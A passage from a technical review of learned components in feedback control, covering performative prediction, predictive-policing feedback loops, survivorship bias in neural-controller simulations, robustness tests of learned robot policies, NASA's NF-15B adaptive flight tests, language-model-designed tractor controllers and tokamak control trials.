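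| Tool hanging | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

The percentages are success rates. The researchers attribute the gain from old observations to the smaller accumulated error in earlier states, which makes those states look more like the training data. They also prove that, for smooth plants, either chunks or a delay of k steps limits error growth to (k + 1)^(H/k), when it could otherwise reach 2ᴴ. For H = 20 and k = 10, that is 121 instead of about a million. Delay destabilised the loops in earlier sections because it made good corrections late, but here the copy's corrections themselves compound the error. A delayed controller still reacts late to a real disturbance. Part of its advantage is also unrelated to compounding, because human demonstrators pause, for instance when gripping a handle, and a controller that receives only the present state cannot determine how long the pause has lasted.

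Neither memory nor chunking is enough if the plant is unstable without control. For such plants, Simchowitz and colleagues prove growth of 2ᴴ for every learning method, up to a limit on H that rises with the number of state variables. Only different data or more knowledge can help. They show that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread out enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues produce that spread by adding noise to the commands the plant carries out, while recording the commands the expert intended. In the pair of plants above, the noise would push x₁ away from zero, and the expert's response would reveal the missing gain. Some recordings should stay free of noise, because the noise also shifts the average path. Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of recording, but it requires deliberately disturbing the plant.

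Rounding commands to a fixed set of values would make exact copying possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can compound too.

### When people respond to predictions

If a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and studies what happens when the operator keeps retraining the model on the latest data.

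Let θ be the predicted default rate in percent. Suppose 10% of borrowers would default if the bank added nothing for risk, and each predicted point adds ε points to the real rate. Retraining sets the next prediction to the rate just observed:

θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t).

| ε | Predictions, starting from 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | stays at 10 |
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | settles at 20 |
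| 1.1 | 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 | runs away |

With ε = 1.1, the eighth round of retraining gives a predicted default rate above 100%. A real bank would stop lending before then.

The general theorem says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The three symbols describe the environment and the loss, which is the score that training minimises:

- ε is the sensitivity of the environment. Changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the distribution of the data by at most ε, measured as the smallest average distance the data would have to move.
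- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. A change of one unit in either the parameters or the data changes the slope by at most β.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. Moving the parameters by one unit raises the slope in that direction by at least γ.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1, so the bank's predictions converge if ε is below 1. Requiring εβ/γ to be below 1 is the small-gain test again, with ε as the gain of the environment and β/γ as an upper bound on the gain of retraining.

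Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. With each retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, much like the thermostat with a slow sensor. Their theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which leaves out habits, debts and anything else that builds up over time. Their credit-scoring test used real records but simulated the borrowers' reactions.

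### Later work on convergence

A neural network's loss usually lacks the required curvature, since different weights can give the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on the predictions instead of the weights. This is also more realistic, because a borrower reacts to an interest rate and never sees the weights that produced it.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. In the bank's equation, this can help if people react against the prediction, as drivers do when they avoid a road with a forecast traffic jam, so that θ(t+1) = 10 − 1.1θ(t). The predictions then run 10, −1, 11.1, −2.2, with growing swings. If each round instead uses the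 average of the last two rounds of data, the swings die out and the prediction settles near 4.8. For the bank at ε = 1.1, where each round pushes the prediction in the same direction as the last, averaging only slows the growth.

The original conditions still apply to plain retraining. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the theorem and says that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails.

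### Whether the stable point is a good one

At ε = 0.5 the bank predicts that 20% of borrowers will default, and 20% do. The prediction is accurate and retraining would not change it, yet half of those defaults happen only because of the prediction.

Retraining cannot correct this, even if defaults count in the loss. Suppose the loss is half the squared error of the prediction plus 5 for each percentage point of defaults. At θ = 20 the loss is 100. At θ = 10 the real default rate is 15%, so the error adds 12.5 and the defaults add 75, for a total of 87.5, the lowest possible loss. Retraining still ends at 20 because each round treats the default rate in the data as fixed.

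A stable point may not be the most accurate choice. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no outcome in which the stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the one with the smallest squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the strength of the real pattern. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the stable parameter is 0.13 and the most accurate one is 0.2. At 0.2, the model predicts 70% for an outcome that happens 65% of the time. This exaggeration adds some error, but it also makes people's behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by a larger amount.

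They also prove that stable and optimal points lie within 2L_zε/γ of each other, where L_z is how fast the loss changes with the data, so the points are close if the environment barely responds. For stronger responses, with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where the only stable point is the worst choice available, even though retraining is guaranteed to converge.

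### Predictive policing

The best-known social example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that systems such as PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones.

An urn is a simple model of how a loop could produce such a pattern. Two districts have the same crime rate, and the urn holds one ball for each, in different colours. Every morning the police draw a ball, send the day's patrol to that district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes later patrols more likely to go to that district. The split of patrols eventually settles, but every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.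 If instead patrols find a crime on 11% of days in one district and 10% in the other, the first district's share of patrols slowly approaches 100%, although it has only 52% of the crime.

The urn model is an imperfect guide to real policing because it counts only crimes that patrols find, while residents also report crimes regardless of where the patrols are. If the two districts report equally, even a small share of these reports pulls the split back towards half. But the pull can be very weak. If a tenth of the records come from residents, the number of records has to grow about a thousandfold to halve an imbalance. Residents of one district may also report crimes more readily than residents of the other.

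The loop is also fairly easy to break in theory. If the police divide each find by the probability that the patrol would be in that district, finds in rarely visited districts count for more, and the record converges to the true proportions. This works only if patrols keep visiting both districts.

The finding about PredPol concerns where it predicted crime. Biased historical records could produce the same map without a feedback loop. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of how the predictions changed as police patrolled according to them.

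## Simulation experiments

In a simulation by Lippi, a frozen network added to a working baseline controller made the loop diverge in 64 of 100 runs. The results table still shows the network tracking better than the baseline, because its averages leave out those 64 runs.

### A joint with a hidden cubic term

The plant is a Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a spring whose stiffness changes with displacement. Here it represents one joint of a wearable robot:

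x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) + 0.15x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k),

where x is the angle in radians, u is the command and w is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. Without control, a small deviation grows by 5% a step, and the cubic term makes large ones grow faster. The baseline is a PD controller, which is a PID controller without the integral term. Its gains are 0.60 on the error and 0.25 on the change in error.

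Lippi first ran the baseline alone for 150 steps, with a target that swung slowly by 0.3 radians in each direction, then trained a network with eight hidden neurons on the recorded data. At 0.3 radians the cubic term adds only 0.004 per step, about a sixth of the typical noise, so the data barely reflected it. In the second phase, Lippi froze the network and used it to correct the baseline's commands while the target swung much further. The cubic term adds 0.15 per step at 1 radian and 1.2 at 2 radians. In the third phase, the network kept learning at every step, with a cap on the gradient to limit how fast its weights could change.

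Lippi distinguishes three errors. The identification error is the bias from closed-loop data that the previous section described. The action error is the performance lost to the distribution shift that the network causes. The tracking error is the error that remains while online learning follows a moving optimum. The simulation measures the tracking error as the mean squared distance between the joint and its target.

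To separate the first two errors, Lippi repeated the frozen test with a method that removes the identification bias. The size of the joint's swing was still wrong by 48%, and the tracking error was 0.212, about the same as for the baseline alone. This is good evidence that bias was not the main problem, but weaker evidence for the action error, because the target changed when the network entered the loop. Any model fitted at 0.3 radians would lack the cubic term, whether the network or the new target moved the joint further out. Running the frozen network with the original small target would have shown how much of the shift the network causes by itself.

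### Averaging over the survivors

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| baseline alone | 0.204 | 0.001 |
| frozen network added | 0.122 | 0.010 |
| online learning with the cap | 0.0044 | 0.0000 |
| slow online learning | 0.710 | 14.0 |
| fast online learning without the cap | 19.3 | 1.4 |

Every row covers only the 36 runs in which the frozen network did not diverge. Lippi excluded the others because their errors were undefined or infinite, but gives no criterion for divergence. The simulated joint cannot turn past 5 radians, so even a failed run should have a finite tracking error. A joint stuck at that limit, with a target that swings evenly around zero, has a mean squared error of at least 25. If the joint got stuck there early in all 64 failed runs, the frozen network's average over 100 runs would be about 16, or roughly 80 times the baseline's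 figure in the table.

An average over the surviving runs measures only how well the controller tracks when it does not fail. Failed runs are left out, so a controller can fail more often without its score getting worse. If 99 runs had diverged and the last one had tracked well, the table would have shown an excellent result. The median over all runs would have revealed the problem, because the frozen network's median run was a failure.

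The exclusion also affects the other rows. The 0.0044 for online learning comes from runs in which even the frozen network did not fail. Lippi does not report how online learning did in the other 64 runs, where it was most needed, or how often the baseline failed on its own.

One of the 36 remaining runs probably failed too. One run with an error of about 22 and 35 runs with errors of about 0.09 would produce the slow learner's mean of 0.71 and variance of 14. Any other set of 36 errors with the same mean and variance must also include one of about 20 or more. The slow learner therefore seems to have usually tracked better than the frozen network and to have lost control of the joint completely once, whereas Lippi concludes that it could not keep up with the moving optimum. The fast learner's large error and small variance mean that the joint was close to its limits for much of nearly every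 run.

Tracking error can also look small because the plant stops moving. Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, compared ten controllers for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, with 30 simulated runs each. The controller with the lowest tracking error, 0.055 metres, never finished the route. It followed the first straight half almost perfectly and then stopped at the corner, and the error was measured only over the part it had travelled. PID control finished all 30 runs with an error of 0.215 metres, and two of the four reinforcement-learning policies did so with errors of about 0.14 metres. Another policy flipped the vehicle in 30% of its runs. Thirty successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of 89%, so the test cannot rank the successful controllers by reliability.

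### Where the theorem stops applying

Lippi's first theorem gives the size of the shift that a frozen network causes:

Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹ Λ θ̃.

Here θ̃ is the error in the network's parameters, Λ is the effect of the parameters on the next state, and Φ is the factor by which one step of the loop multiplies a small deviation. The theorem assumes that the baseline keeps Φ below 1 in size. For this plant, leaving out the network's own slope, the condition is

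1.05 − 0.60 + 0.45x² < 1,

which holds only while x is within about 1.1 radians of zero. The derivative gain does not change this limit.

If the network's command is wrong by a constant 0.1, a joint resting near zero moves by 0.1/0.55, or 0.18 radians. For a joint resting at 1 radian, the formula gives a shift of a whole radian, but in the real plant an outward push of 0.1 leaves no resting point, so the joint moves to its limit. It stays there because at 5 radians the plant pushes outward by 19 per step and the baseline pulls back by about 3.

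The theorem covers only the beginning of the failure, so the simulation does not contradict it. Lippi describes the initial shift as a catalyst that moves the plant into a region where the local analysis no longer holds. In one run, the calculated sensitivity of the joint's path to the network's weights reached about 4 × 10¹⁴, although the theorem predicts it stays bounded.

The theorem also doesn't predict how often loops like this fail, which depends on the target and the strength of the baseline. With the target at zero and no noise, this baseline can bring the joint back from about 1.9 radians, or from about 2.6 radians if its proportional gain is raised from 0.60 to 1.05. The 64% figure applies only to one combination of plant, baseline and target, and even for that combination, the estimate from 100 runs has an uncertainty range of about 54% to 73%.

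A second theorem shows that online learning converges if the learning rate is below 2/L, where L is the greatest curvature of the loss. The limit exists for the same reason that corrections stronger than c = 2 made the error grow in the cruise-control table at the start. The theorem applies only if the baseline makes any two runs converge to each other for every fixed set of weights, and this baseline does so only near zero. Lippi acknowledges that nobody can practically check the conditions for this plant, and uses the cap on the gradient instead. The good result for online learning is evidence that the cap worked here, but it has little bearing on the theorem.

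A classical adaptive controller (MRAC) also stayed bounded, with a tracking error of 0.0062. The network's typical error was about 3.8 degrees and MRAC's was about 4.5, a small advantage for a component that is much harder to analyse. Lippi attributes MRAC's remaining error to its inability to represent the cubic term, but a designer who suspected such a term could add x³ to the signals that MRAC adjusts.

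### Eight neurons that did no harm

By contrast, *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* reports no failures with a similar arrangement. It adds a recurrent network with eight units to a PID controller and tests the pair on three families of simulated plants, including Duffing oscillators. Each family had 64 test plants, with 128 episodes per plant and 20 separately trained networks, for a total of 163,840 runs per family.

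The comparison with Lippi is not controlled because the plants differ, but the training also differs, and that probably matters. These networks were trained inside the loop on whole episodes, so the training data included their effect on the plant. The PID controller also had integral action, and the actuator could hold the plant at the test targets.

The network brought little benefit. Starting from a heavily tuned PID controller, it reduced the cost by 3.5% for the two oscillator families and by 1.9% for the third family. Starting from an ordinary PID controller, it ended 3.7% better than the heavily tuned one on linear oscillators but 14% worse on Duffing oscillators. Before generating the test data, the researchers had set 5% as the threshold for a worthwhile improvement, and no family reached it. The benefit was small even though the network had plenty of control authority. On Duffing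 oscillators, its output was on average as large as the whole command sent to the plant.

The researchers used simulation to investigate where the small gain came from. When they gave the same extra training to the PID controller alone, it achieved 22% of the gain on Duffing oscillators and 87% in the third family, so the network contributed little there. To avoid averaging only over runs that did not fail, they gave each failed run a fixed penalty and compared failure rates separately from cost.

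### Altered plants and fair baselines

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, compared a reinforcement-learning policy with a classical controller for a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). They argue that earlier studies favoured learning by tuning the classical controller by hand, often for a different task, or by withholding information about the path ahead. They gave both controllers the same objective, practice tasks and information. Each score below is an average over 1,000 runs, out of a maximum of 15.

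| Simulated quadrotor | Learned | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| as in training | 14.2 | 13.4 |
| mass, inertia and thrust varied, not in training | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| motor lag and limits added, not in training | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| motor lag and limits added, also in training | 13.1 | 12.6 |

With equal tuning, the learned policy and the classical controller performed almost equally well on the original plant. On a version with an arm attached, the classical controller scored slightly higher, 13.8 to 13.6. The learned policy reacted faster but settled with a small offset. In a test of catching a thrown ball, with 0.79 seconds to reach it, the learned policy caught 65% of the balls and the classical controller caught 30%. With two seconds, both caught nearly all of them.

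The third row is the exception. The learned policy relied on switching the motors between extremes, which real motors cannot do instantly. Changes to the quadrotor's mass had done little harm to the policy's performance, so its tolerance of one kind of change did not predict its tolerance of another.

Legged robots show the same sensitivity. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that had learned to walk on one simulated humanoid, with 40 runs per condition. The policy met the benchmark's walking requirement on the original robot. It succeeded in 62.5% of runs when the motors were 20% weaker, and in only 5% when there was sensor noise and a delay of one time step. A policy trained with varied physics, noise and delay succeeded in at least 87.5% of runs under every change in that test, but it walked slowly when there was noise and delay.

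Controllers without neural networks can have the same weakness. Wei, Ali and colleagues also had AI coding agents write such controllers as ordinary programs. Three of these matched the learned policy's score on the humanoid, but all three failed every run with weaker motors. When the task required robustness as well as speed, two of nine attempts produced a program that succeeded in at least 94% of runs under each change. The brittleness seems to come from optimising for a single version of the plant. Learned policies did better under hard pushes, where the one trained on varied conditions succeeded in 95% of runs and the best agent-written program in 67.5%. Each learned result comes from a single trained policy, so another training run might give a different result.

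Some comparisons favour learning more clearly. *CycleRL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned policy kept a simulated bicycle upright in 99.9% of runs, more often than the classical controllers tested. Such margins depend on how well the classical controllers were tuned. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026), matched tuning moved one classical controller from last place to first.

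The number of runs also matters. In 42 of the 115 failed attempts in *ControlHarbor*, the program had passed all five of its practice runs. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% after five successes in five runs, compared with 7% after 40 in 40. Extra runs are easy to add in simulation, so there is rarely a good reason to stop at five.

### What the simulator leaves out

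The quadrotor policy failed when motor lag was added to the simulator, and training with motor lag fixed the problem. More runs in the simpler simulator, which left out motor lag, would not have revealed the failure, so somebody first had to know that motor lag mattered.

A successful hardware test does not necessarily show that the simulator was accurate. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a learned policy that swings up a pendulum on a moving board and balances it. In simulation, with 500 runs per setting, the policy's success rate fell as the delay rose from 5 to 10 milliseconds. The policy succeeded more often on the physical pendulum than in simulation, mainly because the real board moved less violently.

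Lippi's equation omits delay, sensor error, friction and any limit on the motor's force. Delay or a weaker motor could make a real joint fail more often than the simulated one, but friction might slow its escape enough for the baseline to recover it.

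## Flight tests and laboratory hardware

In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a small neural network that adjusted its controls in flight. The network tended to improve the aircraft's stability when engineers had deliberately destabilised it, make no noticeable difference when it was working normally, and make it more prone to oscillate when a tail surface was locked in place.

### A small network beside a flight controller

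The NF-15B was a research aircraft with extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of its wings. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe how the system worked. The baseline controller used simplified equations of flight to calculate which surface movements would make the aircraft follow a reference model, and a PID controller corrected the remaining error. Separate networks for roll, pitch and yaw added corrections to the commands. Each network was only a weighted sum. For pitch, the correction was

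w₁ × pitch command + w₂ × pitch error + w₃ × accumulated pitch error + w₄ × roll command + w₅ × yaw command + w₆ + w₇ × angle of attack,

where the angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Changing w₂ and w₃ had the same effect as retuning the PID gains, while w₄ created a new path from roll to pitch. The learning rule updated the weights 80 times a second in the direction that should shrink the error, with e-modification to limit their growth.

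The engineers restricted the learning in several ways. They simulated moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a healthy aircraft and set each dead zone to 120% of the observed errors. They also limited the size of each weight. A safety monitor called a floating limiter let the network's command move freely within a window, which could drift slowly. The network could therefore make a large, gradual correction for a damaged aircraft but not a large, sudden one. If the command stayed at the edge of the window for too long, or crossed a fixed outer limit, the monitor switched the research system off. According to Bosworth's project slides, *F-15 IFCS*, these shutoffs happened only when pilots made very aggressive inputs.

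With no simulated failure, the network did not harm the aircraft's handling. This was likely because the dead zones kept the network from learning from small errors, and a healthy aircraft produced few large ones. Even with a failure, the network's contribution was hard to measure because the baseline controller's integral terms already compensated fairly well. An earlier baseline design had such high gain that the network contributed little during simulated failures. The engineers had to reduce that gain to avoid exciting vibrations in the airframe, which left more of the error for the network to correct.

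### The frozen tail surface

The stabilators, the movable surfaces at the tail, provided most of the NF-15B's pitch and roll control. To simulate a failure, engineers froze the left one either at its normal position for level flight or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pull on the stick then produced only half the usual pitching force, and the aircraft rolled faster than it pitched.

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings below 4 put an aircraft in the top category. With no failure, the pilots gave ratings of 2 to 3 for moving into position and for holding it precisely. The table shows the ratings for holding position, from Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

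| Left stabilator | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| frozen at normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| frozen at normal position | B | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| frozen 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| frozen 2 degrees away | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| frozen 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| frozen 4 degrees away | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 |

Adaptation brought no consistent improvement. Pilot A first rated the frozen stabilator 6 for moving into position and 5 for holding it, but an unrelated fault ended that flight before the network could be switched on. On a later flight with the same failure, pilot A rated both tasks 3 without adaptation and 3 again with it. The improvement between flights came from practice, so comparing the adaptive run with the first flight would overstate the network's benefit. The test plan put the run without adaptation first, so practice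 should have favoured the network, which makes pilot B's two ratings of 7 harder to dismiss.

Pilot B gave those ratings because of a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections lag so far behind the aircraft's motion that they add to it. The pilot acts as a controller with a delay, and the remedy is to lower the loop gain by making smaller corrections. Pilot A described having to "stay out of the loop" when flying the frozen stabilator without adaptation, and pilot B found that the tendency to oscillate disappeared with gentler flying.

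The network improved the pitch response in formation flight. In one of pilot A's runs, the aircraft's natural frequency in pitch rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 rad/s, which made it feel less sluggish, and pulling the stick caused about 30% less unwanted roll. But when pilot B tracked a target through a 3g turn with the stabilator frozen at a 2-degree offset, the pitch rating for precise tracking worsened from 2.5 without adaptation to 6 with it, and a pitch oscillation appeared.

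### A helpful weight and a blocked one

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillation to particular weights. They fixed the weights at the values recorded at the end of each run, put them into a linear model of the aircraft, and changed them one at a time. The main cause was w₄, the path from roll to pitch. As intended, it reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft, but it also distorted the roll response to the stick, which fell off sharply at around 4 to 5 rad/s.

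A weight in the roll network could have corrected this. Increasing its size from 0.15 to its limit of 0.50 restored a normal roll response in the model, with no apparent drawback. In flight the weight hardly changed, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The engineers had based that dead zone on errors in a healthy aircraft, so it prevented learning that the failed aircraft needed.

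This also explains why pilot B had no oscillation with the stabilator 4 degrees away, although that failure looked more severe. In that run w₄ was also fairly large, but the roll weight offset it. The larger jolt when the stabilator moved may have pushed the roll error outside its dead zone long enough to adjust the roll weight. If so, the milder failure produced worse handling because it gave the network less to learn from.

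### The pilot as a second learner

Pilots also adapt. Those flying with the frozen stabilator began, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally when they wanted only to pitch the aircraft. The sideways part of that movement cancelled most of the roll that the failure caused.

Suppose a pilot always adds 0.3 units of sideways stick to each unit of pull. The pitch and roll commands then rise and fall together, so the network cannot determine how much of an error comes from each. This is the excitation problem described in the section on components that keep learning, caused here by the pilot's habit. As they learn, the pilot and the network also change the plant that the other controls. For example, if the network later removes the unwanted roll, the same diagonal stick movement will roll the aircraft the other way until the pilot unlearns it.

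The flights did not isolate this interaction, so its contribution to the oscillations is unknown. Bomben and colleagues suggest having guest pilots fly the large failures without practising on smaller ones. That would give a true first impression, which matters because a pilot whose aircraft has just been damaged has not practised flying it in that state.

### The destabilised aircraft

The benefit was clearer in the other simulated failure. The canards normally moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft close to neutral stability. Engineers multiplied this movement by a negative number, so the canards moved the wrong way and made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth gives the resulting phase margins in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*.

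| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | not flown |

The failure lowered the loop gain towards the minimum needed for stability, and the network then raised it. At a multiplier of −1.5, an 18% loss of gain would have made the loop unstable without adaptation, compared with a 44% loss with it.

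These margins come from a test in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency. Bosworth fixed the weights at their average during the test, so the margins do not account for the weights changing. At −1.5, the pilot repeated the test without resetting the network, and the weights kept changing until one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but the loop gain had risen further, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and produced signs of a resonance near 15 rad/s. Further increases in gain could eventually have excited vibrations in the airframe.

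The learning rule used tracking error and had no measure of the stability margin, so it could respond to a shrinking margin only after oscillations began. The rule also could not remove all of the error, because the aircraft could not keep up with the fastest stick movements. Pilots don't normally fly that way, but Bosworth notes that gusts or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect on the weights.

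### The Gen2a redesign

NASA called the original network Gen2 and its replacement Gen2a. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* why Gen2 tended towards high gain. Some of its inputs included the PID controller's output, which was calculated from the same error as the learning signal. The two usually had the same sign, so their product kept pushing a weight in one direction, as in the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found. A delay of about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds between the network and the flight computer added errors that no weight could remove. The growing gain could cause oscillations, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster.

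Gen2a used the reference model's acceleration as an input in place of the signal that contained the PID output. Each axis had a single dead zone instead of a separate one for each weight, because under Gen2 some weights had been learning while others were blocked. The dead zone for roll was 2 degrees per second. Gen2a also learned more slowly during large manoeuvres and used weight decay. Its yaw network learned from errors in the sideslip angle.

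| Left stabilator frozen at normal position | No adaptation | Gen2 | Gen2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest roll-rate error in banking manoeuvres | 14°/s | about the same or worse | 7°/s |
| average rating for holding formation | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The roll-rate errors are better evidence than the average ratings, even though pilots can't repeat their inputs exactly. The averages depend on very few flights. The average of 4 matches the individual ratings of 5, 3 and 4 in the earlier table, where the 5 came from pilot A's unpractised first attempt. Without it, the average is 3.5 and Gen2a's advantage shrinks to half a point. Because Gen2a combined all the changes, the flights cannot show which of them helped.

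### Chosen failures and a pilot ready to disengage

The NF-15B flights showed that this network could cause a roll oscillation on a real aircraft, and they provided enough data to find the reason. Showing that a network is safe takes far more flights than the one needed to reveal and explain such a problem, especially when two pilots disagree as much as these did about the same failure.

The team also avoided the conditions in which severe damage was most likely. They started with mild failures and excluded larger ones, which would have jolted the aircraft if the research system switched off. They planned only manoeuvres with predicted structural loads below 70% of the design limit, although a few loads on the ailerons reached 84%. Pilots could disengage the system at any time. Because the monitors, limits and people all contributed to safety, a safe landing under these conditions doesn't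 show much about what the network would have done alone.

Unforeseen failures were harder to test. Bomben and colleagues had to do so much tuning, often in the piloted simulator, that they thought it contradicted the promise of handling such failures. The simulator also overestimated how much the early canard failures would destabilise the real aircraft. This gave the network less opportunity to show a benefit, so the engineers had to program larger failures. Underestimating the effect would have been more dangerous, so it makes sense to start with small failures.

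### Language models write a steering network

A recent tractor test used a frozen network whose weights were written by two language models. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, started with a 253-weight network that reinforcement learning had trained to steer a different tractor. The new tractor's steering responded much more slowly, with a dead time of 0.45 seconds instead of 0.2 and a lag of 0.75 seconds instead of 0.2. In simulation, the old network steered the tractor more than 2 metres off course on 352 of 512 test paths.

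OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received the weights and the tractor's equations as text. They could not run code. Each could submit up to 25 sets of weights and received simulation results after each valid submission. Each model had one session to repair the old network and another to write a controller into a network whose weights were all zero.

Oksanen also tested whether the models could analyse stability, using an earlier network and four versions of the plant. Both models correctly determined whether each loop was stable, the range of gains that kept it stable, and whether it had a limit cycle. When asked how each weight affected stability, Astra got the direction right for all 248 weights scored and Fable for 227. Oksanen checked these answers against an exact linear model. In the design sessions, Fable stated the control law it had written into the zero network,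 and the gains it gave were within 3% of the measured ones.

Correct analysis did not guarantee a working controller. In ten separate attempts without simulation results, Fable always recognized that the wheels lagged behind the command and the loop oscillated. Only two of its repairs completed all the test paths, and three made the network worse. With simulation results, Astra's repair completed every path and Fable's failed on one. Both controllers written from scratch completed every path, but a random search given 1,000 simulations never found one that did. The linear model covers only small deviations and ignores steering limits, so a loop that is stable in the analysis can still leave the path after a sharp reversal.

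In the field, the tractor drove 2.8 kilometres in 51 minutes, and the operator in the cab did not have to intervene. Each of eight controllers steered two scored lanes of about 107 metres. The table compares some of them with pure pursuit, a standard method that steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead.

| Controller | Average error in simulation | Error in the field |
|---|---|---|
| old network retrained by reinforcement learning | 2.8 cm | 12.6 cm |
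| pure pursuit | 7.0 cm | 18.5 cm |
| Fable's repair | 9.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Fable's controller from zero | 7.0 cm | 27.8 cm |

Fable's repair was the least accurate of the four language-model controllers in simulation but the most accurate in the field. The field path differed from the simulated one, and the simulation left out the field's slope. Neither pure pursuit nor the networks had integral action, so the slope's constant sideways pull caused a steady error. Oksanen therefore does not use the field results to rank the designs.

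The test shows that a controller written this way can steer a real machine, but it is weaker evidence of reliability. Even with all eight controllers pooled, 51 minutes without an intervention is statistically compatible with needing one every 17 minutes on average. The unrepaired network was not tested on the tractor, so the only evidence that it needed repair comes from the simulation.

### Trials in fusion machines

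A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot ionised gas. Without control, any vertical displacement of a tall, narrow plasma grows exponentially, and the resulting forces can damage the machine. On EXL-50U, a tokamak in China, 95 of 251 recent discharges ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical displacement caused 77% of these disruptions.

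Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy in simulation, froze it, and let it control the plasma's vertical position during more than ten discharges. In seven of these, they compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds under the policy. Both usually kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, but the policy used less voltage in all seven. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the policy, because the PID controller had already been regulating the plasma when the policy took over. It also covers only 0.7 seconds of learned control in total.

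One discharge lasted long enough to show a weakness in the policy. The policy held the plasma steady for 100 milliseconds, but then the plasma current began to fall, which changed the plant. The plasma drifted from its target and oscillated more and more. Xing and colleagues leave this period out of their comparison of the seven discharges. They also exclude the large movements that followed when the normal controller resumed control, although the policy may have contributed to them by handing back a plasma that was already oscillating.

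Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, tried a harder task at DIII-D, a tokamak in the United States. Their policies controlled how the plasma's rotation or electron temperature varied from its centre to its edge. They learned a model of the plasma from about 16,000 past discharges and trained the policies on that model. Because live measurements are noisier than the cleaned-up records, they also trained a network to imitate the live signals. In simulated tests with these imitated signals, training the policies on them cut the total penalty in the rotation task by more than half.

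Sonker and colleagues had time for only two discharges on the real machine. The typical error was about 20% of the average target for rotation and 52% for temperature, and the plasma was on average 40% too hot. In the rotation test, the instruments recorded a sudden spike that the researchers attribute largely to measurement error. The policy responded by turning down the heating beams, which also spin the plasma, and the rotation fell too far before the policy brought it back up. The training did not include sensor and actuator dropouts, which are common in real discharges. The researchers call the discharges demonstrations, and they had no opportunity to run a conventional controller on the same targets for comparison.

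## Systems in everyday operation

Most of what engineers know about learned components in everyday use comes from cooling systems. A large cooling plant runs for months at a time and logs its temperatures and energy use every few minutes, so engineers can see the effect of a change of controller in the records.

### Commercial buildings

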